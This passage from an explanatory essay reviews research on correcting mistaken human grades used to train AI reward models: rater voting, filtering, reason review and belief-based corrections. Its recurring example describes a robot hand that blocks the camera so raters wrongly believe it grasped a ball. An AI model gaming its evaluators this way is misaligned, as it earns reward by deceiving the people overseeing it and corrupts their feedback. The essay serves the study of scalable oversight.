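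The methods behind these gains don't remove shared errors. Ai and colleagues also tested these methods on four-option exam questions, selected because at least two of four strong models had picked the same wrong answer. Majority voting was right on 17.2% of the questions, the reversed rule on 18.7% and the weighted votes on 24.8%. Random guessing would be right on about 25%.

### Removing inconsistent raters

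A developer can also remove raters who seem unreliable instead of weighting them. Ghafouri and colleagues examined the effect of this in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. They report that removing the more inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether answering was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency indirectly. They had three LLMs sort the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, then divided the variation in each rater's scores within a theme by the variation in random selections of the same rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means a rater's scores vary about as much within a theme as across all prompts, which the researchers take as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

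But prompts on the same theme can differ a lot in how harmful they are. PluriHarms has one prompt about children tormenting a cat and another requesting a graphic account of the cat's injuries and decline. A rater who gives the first 40 and the second 90 may be making a sensible distinction, but this measure counts the difference as inconsistency. A rater who judges prompts by their level of dangerous detail and pays little attention to theme could easily be marked for removal.

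The 18.6% is also hard to interpret. In an appendix, the researchers say they repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. They don't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%. If the dataset has about 150 prompts, the 18.6% is both counts added together, and removing the less consistent half flipped only about 11% of verdicts. Removing a random half of the raters would probably also flip some verdicts, but the researchers don't report that comparison.

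Filtering out the less consistent raters seems to make the grades stricter, because the more consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Nobody knows whether that brings the verdicts closer to the raters' informed grades. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering would improve a reward model.

### Whether inconsistency shows misunderstanding

Inconsistent ratings often have causes other than misunderstanding. In PRISM, the collection of chatbot ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a person rated identical replies to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One rater gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" a 10, a 50 and a 100 as a reply to "Hello". Misunderstanding seems unlikely to explain these scores, because the exchange was a simple greeting.

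The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to raters having no real preference. In another 14, they thought the rater had judged the reply by different standards on different occasions. For example, a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model can seem balanced one day and evasive the next. Only four cases seemed to involve confusion about the task or a failure to read the reply, such as a score of 47 for a chatbot that had just repeated the user's question. The counts are rough because the researchers relied on their own judgement of what a person could plausibly prefer.

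Missing knowledge might explain some of the other inconsistencies. PluriHarms includes two requests for ways to push a nuclear reactor to dangerous power levels, one about overriding "boron control systems" and the other about "manipulating boron levels". One person rated the first 100 and the second 0, and 24% of raters scored the two more than 30 points apart. Only 5% did so for a pair of prompts about Goldman Sachs, though those prompts scored close to zero on average, which left less room for large differences. Ghafouri and colleagues think raters were reacting to the wording. Some may not have known that boron slows a reactor down, so the second request could have sounded harmless to them. Explaining what boron does and asking for the ratings again would help to test this.

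Consistency checks miss raters who make the same mistake every time, so a filter based on these checks could keep raters with firm false beliefs and remove those who were unsure.

### Asking raters to re-examine their reasons

Another approach is to ask raters why they gave a grade and let them reconsider it. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) did this with 500 sentence pairs from the same source as Kohli's main test. Four raters trained in computational linguistics each gave every pair one or more labels and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, each rater saw all the reasons for each pair, including their own, without names, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label.

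A label counts as an error if no rater who gave it still accepts their own reason for it. If at least one rater still does, the label stays, even if the other raters disagree. The definition therefore allows several reasonable answers to the same question.

In one pair, the first sentence says that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents apiece for preprints, and the second says that preprints can cost as much as $5. One rater thought the first implied the second and wrote "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper", apparently misreading cents as dollars. This rater rejected that reason in the second round. Another rater had seen a contradiction between 5 cents and $5, but no longer stood by it. The other two had noticed that the text says only how low the price might be, not how high, and they stood by that reason. Their label, "neither", was the only one left after the second round.

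The raters rejected 221 of their own 1,933 reasons, or about 11%. Of the 878 different labels they had given to the 500 pairs, 129 were errors under the strict definition. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also report self-identified errors in 188 pairs (37.6%). This is more than the number of erroneous labels, so it presumably includes every pair for which a rater rejected a reason, even if another rater's reason kept the label from counting as an error.

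Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (where 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.35 at first. It rose to 0.50 without the labels that raters had given and later rejected, and to 0.69 when the researchers kept only the labels whose reasons most of the other raters accepted. Removing unpopular labels should raise agreement somewhat, so the remaining disagreement is more informative. After the raters had withdrawn their own mistakes, each pair of sentences still had an average of 1.5 labels, down from about 1.8. Some of the original disagreement was therefore error, but much of it was between people who had reread the sentences, seen the other side's reasons and still held their view.

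The results also show that it is risky to treat an unpopular answer as a mistake. A hundred crowdworkers had labelled the same pairs for an earlier project. Of the 100 VariErr labels that these crowdworkers chose least often, only 35 were errors according to the raters who had given them. When the trained raters judged one another's reasons, 47 of the 100 labels they supported least were errors. GPT-4, which also read the reasons, found 46.

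*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses the two rounds to estimate how difficult each pair is and how the raters consistently differ from one another. With only one round, a developer would find it much harder to tell a consistent difference from a one-time mistake.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues didn't test the method on AI outputs, but a developer could ask raters to give reasons for their grades and review those reasons later. This would be expensive, since each rater in their study spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second for 500 short pairs. Raters might also abandon a reasonable minority view after seeing that everyone else gave a different reason, although hiding the names should reduce that pressure.

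The second round works best for mistakes that a rater can spot by rereading, such as confusing cents with dollars. The raters saw one another's reasons but no new evidence, so a rater with a false belief about the world could have accepted the same reason both times. To catch such errors, the developer would have to show raters the relevant facts before the second round.

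## Treating a grade as a verdict on what the rater believed

Estimated error rates help a developer decide how far to trust a grade, but even a mistaken grade can contain useful information. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose interpreting a grade as a judgment of what the rater believed the AI did. The raters who approved of the robot hand in front of the ball wrongly believed it had grasped the ball, but they did value a grasp. The developer should therefore treat their approval as a grade for a grasp. The paper is theoretical, and several of its assumptions are untested.

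### Features, beliefs and values

The method describes each output by its features, which are the properties the rater cares about. Each feature has an actual strength, a, and a believed strength, b, which is what the rater infers from the video or log. It also has a value, v, which is how much the rater cares about it. Adding up over all the features gives

grade = Σ b·v
true worth = Σ a·v

The values are the same in both sums, so the true worth corresponds to the rater's informed grade. Lang's earlier work on partial observation used the same idea, but there the rater needed a belief about every possible run, which is much harder to write down than a short list of features.

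Suppose the robot's raters care about two features, whether the hand is near the ball and whether it has grasped the ball. They grade two videos. In one, the hand blocks the camera's view and seems to hold the ball. In the other, it is plainly beside the ball. (The numbers are invented.)

| Video | Believed features | Actual features | Grade | True worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand in front of the ball | Near, grasped | Near | 1.0 | 0.2 |
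| Hand beside the ball | Near | Near | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The second video shows that "near" is worth 0.2. The first earned 1.0 for "near" and "grasped" together, so "grasped" is worth 0.8. Since the hand in the first video hadn't grasped anything, that video should count as 0.2.

An ordinary reward model would learn to score the trick at 1.0, the same as a real grasp. After the correction, a real grasp still scores 1.0, but the trick scores no higher than an undisguised near miss. If the developer knows what the raters believed, this method can correct an error that every rater shares, unlike majority votes and estimated error rates.

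### When the values can't be separated

From the first video alone, the developer knows only that the values of "near" and "grasped" add up to 1.0. They could be 0.2 and 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1, or even −0.5 and 1.5 if raters dislike a hand that hovers without grasping. The video's true worth would then be 0.2, 0.9 or −0.5. Showing it to more raters would only produce the same sum.

Lang and Forré call this remaining uncertainty ambiguity. A belief model here lists each output's believed and actual features. It is complete if the ambiguity makes no difference to any output's true worth, which is the case when every output's actual features are a weighted combination of the features raters believed they saw in the graded outputs. The two videos meet this condition because raters saw the second one as "near" only, which is what the first one really was.

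The model can be complete even if no rater sees through the trick. Suppose some raters watch the first video on a blurry screen and think there is a 50% chance of a grasp. With the values above, they would grade it 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. Doubling that grade and subtracting the confident raters' grade of 1.0 gives 0.2, the video's correct worth.

In practice, the correction is accurate only if the raters' beliefs differ by a fair amount. If each grade is typically off by 0.1, independently of the other, the corrected worth in this example is off by about 0.22. If the less confident raters were 90% sure of a grasp instead of 50%, the developer would have to multiply their grade by 10 and subtract 9 times the more confident raters' grade. The typical error would then be about 1.3, which is larger than the whole difference in worth between a grasp and a near miss.

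The developer also has to estimate the raters' beliefs correctly. If the raters with the blurry screen were really 70% sure of a grasp, they would give a grade of 0.76. A developer who assumed they were 50% sure would calculate that "near" is worth 0.52, and so would value the trick at more than twice its true worth.

Raters can also overlook something that is there. Lang and Forré give the example of a security vulnerability in code that the rater never detects. Because the rater never believes that a program has the vulnerability, the developer can't learn from the grades how much the rater would mind it. One more grade, for a program in which the rater does notice the vulnerability, can resolve this. The developer could get that grade by planting a vulnerability and pointing it out. For example, if a working program normally gets 1.0 and the rater gives −0.5 to a working program with a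 vulnerability they notice, the vulnerability is worth −1.5. The developer can then subtract 1.5 from the grades of other programs in which the rater missed it. But this correction assumes that the rater would mind the vulnerability equally in every program, and a flaw in a bank's payment system is much worse than the same flaw in a homework exercise.

### Belief models that cover the true one

A developer will rarely know exactly which features a rater has in mind, so Lang and Forré relax the requirement. The developer's belief model only has to cover the true one, which means that, whatever the rater values, some choice of values in the developer's model reproduces both the rater's grades and the true worth of every output.

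The developer's model can use different concepts from the rater's. It might record whether the fingers touch the ball and whether the ball moves with the hand, but have no feature called "grasped". If a weighted sum of those two features always matches what the rater means by "grasped", both in what the rater believes happened and in what actually happened, the difference in concepts doesn't matter.

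If a model is covering, at least one set of values fits the grades and gives every output its true worth. If the model is also complete, every set that fits the grades gives those same worths, so the developer can use any of them and get the right answer.

Meeting one requirement can make the other harder to meet, though. Suppose the robot's raters would dislike being misled and would take off 0.15 if they knew about the trick, so that the first video is really worth 0.05. A model with only "near" and "grasped" can't produce 0.05, so it doesn't cover the true value. Adding a feature called "misleading" fixes this, but no rater believes that either video is misleading, so the grades provide no information about that feature's value and the model is no longer complete. A longer list of features is more likely to include everything the rater cares about, but it also needs more varied grades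 to determine the features' values.

Writing such a list by hand would be hopeless for something like legal advice. Lang and Forré propose building covering belief models from foundation models, the large, broadly trained models behind systems such as chatbots. Foundation models may already represent most of the concepts people use to judge an output. For each output, the foundation model would have to describe both what the AI did and what a rater with limited information would think it did.

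This could work when the foundation model has more information than the rater, such as the full log of an installation. It is less promising when the model and the rater make the same error. If both treat a made-up study as real, the two descriptions will agree and the correction won't change the grade. A foundation model also represents very many concepts, which makes completeness harder to achieve.

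### Working out beliefs and values together

Lang and Forré's method assumes a belief model, but a person's behaviour can also be evidence of what they believe. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, tried to infer beliefs and preferences together. In their examples, a simulated person walks through a small grid of streets to find somewhere to eat.

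In one example, the person takes a long route that passes a closed noodle shop and ends at a vegetarian cafe. They may have wanted noodles and wrongly believed the shop was open. Or they may have wanted the cafe all along and avoided the shorter route because it passes a tempting donut shop. They may also have wandered at random.

The algorithm considers many possible walkers with different tastes, beliefs, susceptibility to temptation and randomness. For each one, it multiplies the probability that the walker would take the observed route by how plausible that walker was to begin with. The route is evidence of a strong liking for noodles if the walker was confident that the noodle shop was open, but it is no evidence either way if they knew the shop was closed. As with the single robot video, the observation narrows down the combinations of beliefs and values without determining either.

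Evans and colleagues compared the algorithm with human judgement. Forty people wrote their own explanations of the long route, and their top three kinds of explanation were the same as the algorithm's. In another test, 50 people saw a walker choose donuts twice and the cafe once. The algorithm gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the cafe and had given in to temptation, and 54% of the people agreed. Both figures are close to an even split, and this test concerned temptation rather than false beliefs. Even where the algorithm and people agree, both could be wrong about a walker's preferences, and the researchers say the field needs a better standard.

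Later methods extend the approach. Gong and Zhang's 2020 method, for example, infers both what a person wants and what they wrongly believe about how their environment works, according to *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025).

### Why behaviour alone can't separate values from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that, without further assumptions, no amount of data can show which grades reflect values and which reflect mistakes. They model a person as a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's mistakes. An observer sees only the actions, and for any reward function, some planner would produce those same actions from it.

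The proof is almost trivial, because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the observed behaviour regardless. Applied to the raters who approved of the robot's trick, it means that all of these accounts fit their choices perfectly:

| What the rater wants | How the rater chooses |
|---|---|
| A grasped ball | Picks the better clip, but mistakes the trick for a grasp |
| Exactly the clips they picked | Picks the better clip and makes no mistakes |
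| Anything except the clips they picked | Always picks the worse clip |
| Nothing | Picks those clips regardless |
| A ball that nobody has grasped | Picks the worse clip, and mistakes the trick for a grasp |

The last row reverses the first row's values and also reverses how the rater chooses, so the choices stay the same. The standard formula for raters' choices has the same symmetry. Changing the sign of both replies' values and of β leaves every probability unchanged:

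σ(β(A − B)) = σ((−β)((−A) − (−B)))

Developers avoid this problem by requiring β to be zero or more, which assumes that raters don't systematically pick what they think is worse. This assumption is usually reasonable, but developers can't confirm it from the choices alone, and at least one contractor has admitted to picking the worst output on purpose.

Choosing wrongly between these accounts could have very bad results. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show that, whatever an AI does, its shortfall is at least half the worst possible one under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

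Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data by preferring the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. The second, third and fourth rows are simple by this measure, because each needs little more than a record of the person's behaviour. The last row's program is only a few symbols longer than the first's. We therefore can't rely on simplicity to pick the first row, and it barely distinguishes a person's values from their exact opposite.

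### Replies to the argument

The weakest step is the claim that the sensible account is more complicated than the odd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the sensible account has to describe human biases in great detail. For example, the last digits of people's social security numbers have influenced what they would pay for goods, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. But the odd accounts also have to describe everything the person does, and the shortest way to do that might be to start from the person's real wants and mistakes, so the sensible account could still be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann present the claim as a conjecture and support it mostly with qualitative arguments. Even if it is wrong, the reversed account remains almost as simple as the sensible one.

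Another reply is that the argument proves too much, because it would also imply that simplicity can't separate the laws of physics from the universe's starting conditions, since a "law" could just be a list of everything that happens. Yet physicists have found useful laws. The comparison is limited, because physicists mainly need to predict what will happen, and can test different laws by setting up new conditions. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer can already predict what the person will do in every situation, and still doesn't know which of those actions are mistakes.

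Raters also talk about their mistakes, but to use what they say as evidence, the developer has to assume that they usually mean it. The statement "I wanted it to grasp the ball, and I thought it had" seems to rule out every row of the table but the first. Strictly speaking, though, making that statement is also behaviour, and a rater who wanted to sabotage the project could say the same thing.

Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative assumptions, and don't think their result makes the problem hopeless. They note that people routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree, so people must already share some of these assumptions. Lang and Forré's method also needs several, including an accurate or covering belief model and values that don't change with the rater's beliefs. The impossibility result means that grades alone can't show whether the belief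 model is right, but it doesn't refute the method.

### Evidence that beliefs change grades

Dandekar and colleagues tested the premise behind belief models in a human study. They used simple interventions to change what raters believed about an AI agent's abilities, and the raters' preferences changed significantly. The researchers didn't test whether a developer could use those beliefs to recover better grades.

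The theory concerns a rater's beliefs about what the agent will do next. For example, a self-driving car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater who expects the car to drive perfectly may prefer the clip of the cliff road. A car trained on that preference may go over the edge if it drives slightly worse than the rater expected.

In a simple version of their calculation, the safe road is worth 0, and the cliff road is worth 1 if the car then drives well and −1 if it doesn't. A rater who thinks the car will drive badly 20% of the time values the cliff road at 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6, and prefers it. If the car will really drive badly 70% of the time, the cliff road is worth 0.3 − 0.7, or −0.4, and a rater who knew this would prefer the safe road.

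The rater in this example is right about what happened in the clip. A belief model that covered only the visible events would miss the error, so it also has to include what raters expect to happen afterwards. Dandekar and colleagues argue that raters should ideally base their preferences on how well the agent can perform after training. In their simulations, beliefs close to this ideal typically gave the best results, and it was often a mistake for raters to assume that the agent would behave perfectly.

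*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyses what happens when the beliefs in such a model are slightly wrong. It uses the same kind of weighted sum as Lang and Forré, and traces how an inaccurate model of the environment distorts the beliefs, then the features of the runs being compared, then the values learned from them. This addresses the problem in the blurry-screen example, where a modest error about the raters' confidence more than doubled the trick's estimated worth. This analysis is theoretical too, so it doesn't show how large these errors are with human raters.

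### What a developer could do now

Developers don't need a foundation model to start using this idea. They can ask raters what they think an output did and compare the answers with what it really did:

1. Before grading, the rater answers a few short questions about the output, such as whether the hand is holding the ball, and says how sure they are.
2. For a sample of outputs, the developer finds out what really happened, for example from a second camera, the full log or a larger set of tests.
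3. The developer estimates the values that best explain the raters' grades, given their answers.
4. The developer applies those values to what really happened.
5. Some raters then learn the truth and grade the same outputs again, which shows whether the corrected grades were close to their informed grades.

The first step is useful even without the others. If two raters give the same video very different grades, and one thought the hand held the ball while the other thought it missed, they disagree about a fact, which a second camera can settle. If both thought it held the ball, they probably differ in their values or standards. OpenAI's contractors already write down what they think a user wants, and they could add a similar note on what they think the reply did.

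The questions have to come before the grade, because raters who have already approved a video might say they saw a grasp to justify themselves. Asking the questions can also change the grade by making raters look more closely. This may improve accuracy, but the values estimated from these grades may not explain older grades that raters gave without the questions.

Raters' reports can also depend on what they think the reports are for. In the dress-code experiment, raters who knew the rule reported most of the banned features less often than raters who only described the photos. A developer who collected descriptions from one group and grades from another would be combining two different sets of beliefs, so the same rater should provide both, under the same instructions.

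If the developer knows what happened in every video, it is simpler to tell the raters and let them grade again. The correction is more useful when a developer has many old grades, or when the truth is available but would take raters too long to read. It can't help with an output nobody can check, because the formula for true worth needs the actual features.

The regrading in the last step tests the method most directly and can also show what the developer's model has left out. In the robot example, the correction predicts that raters who see the hand from the side will lower their grade from 1.0 to 0.2. If they lower it to 0.05 instead, they probably care about something besides "near" and "grasped", and the developer could ask them whether they minded being misled.
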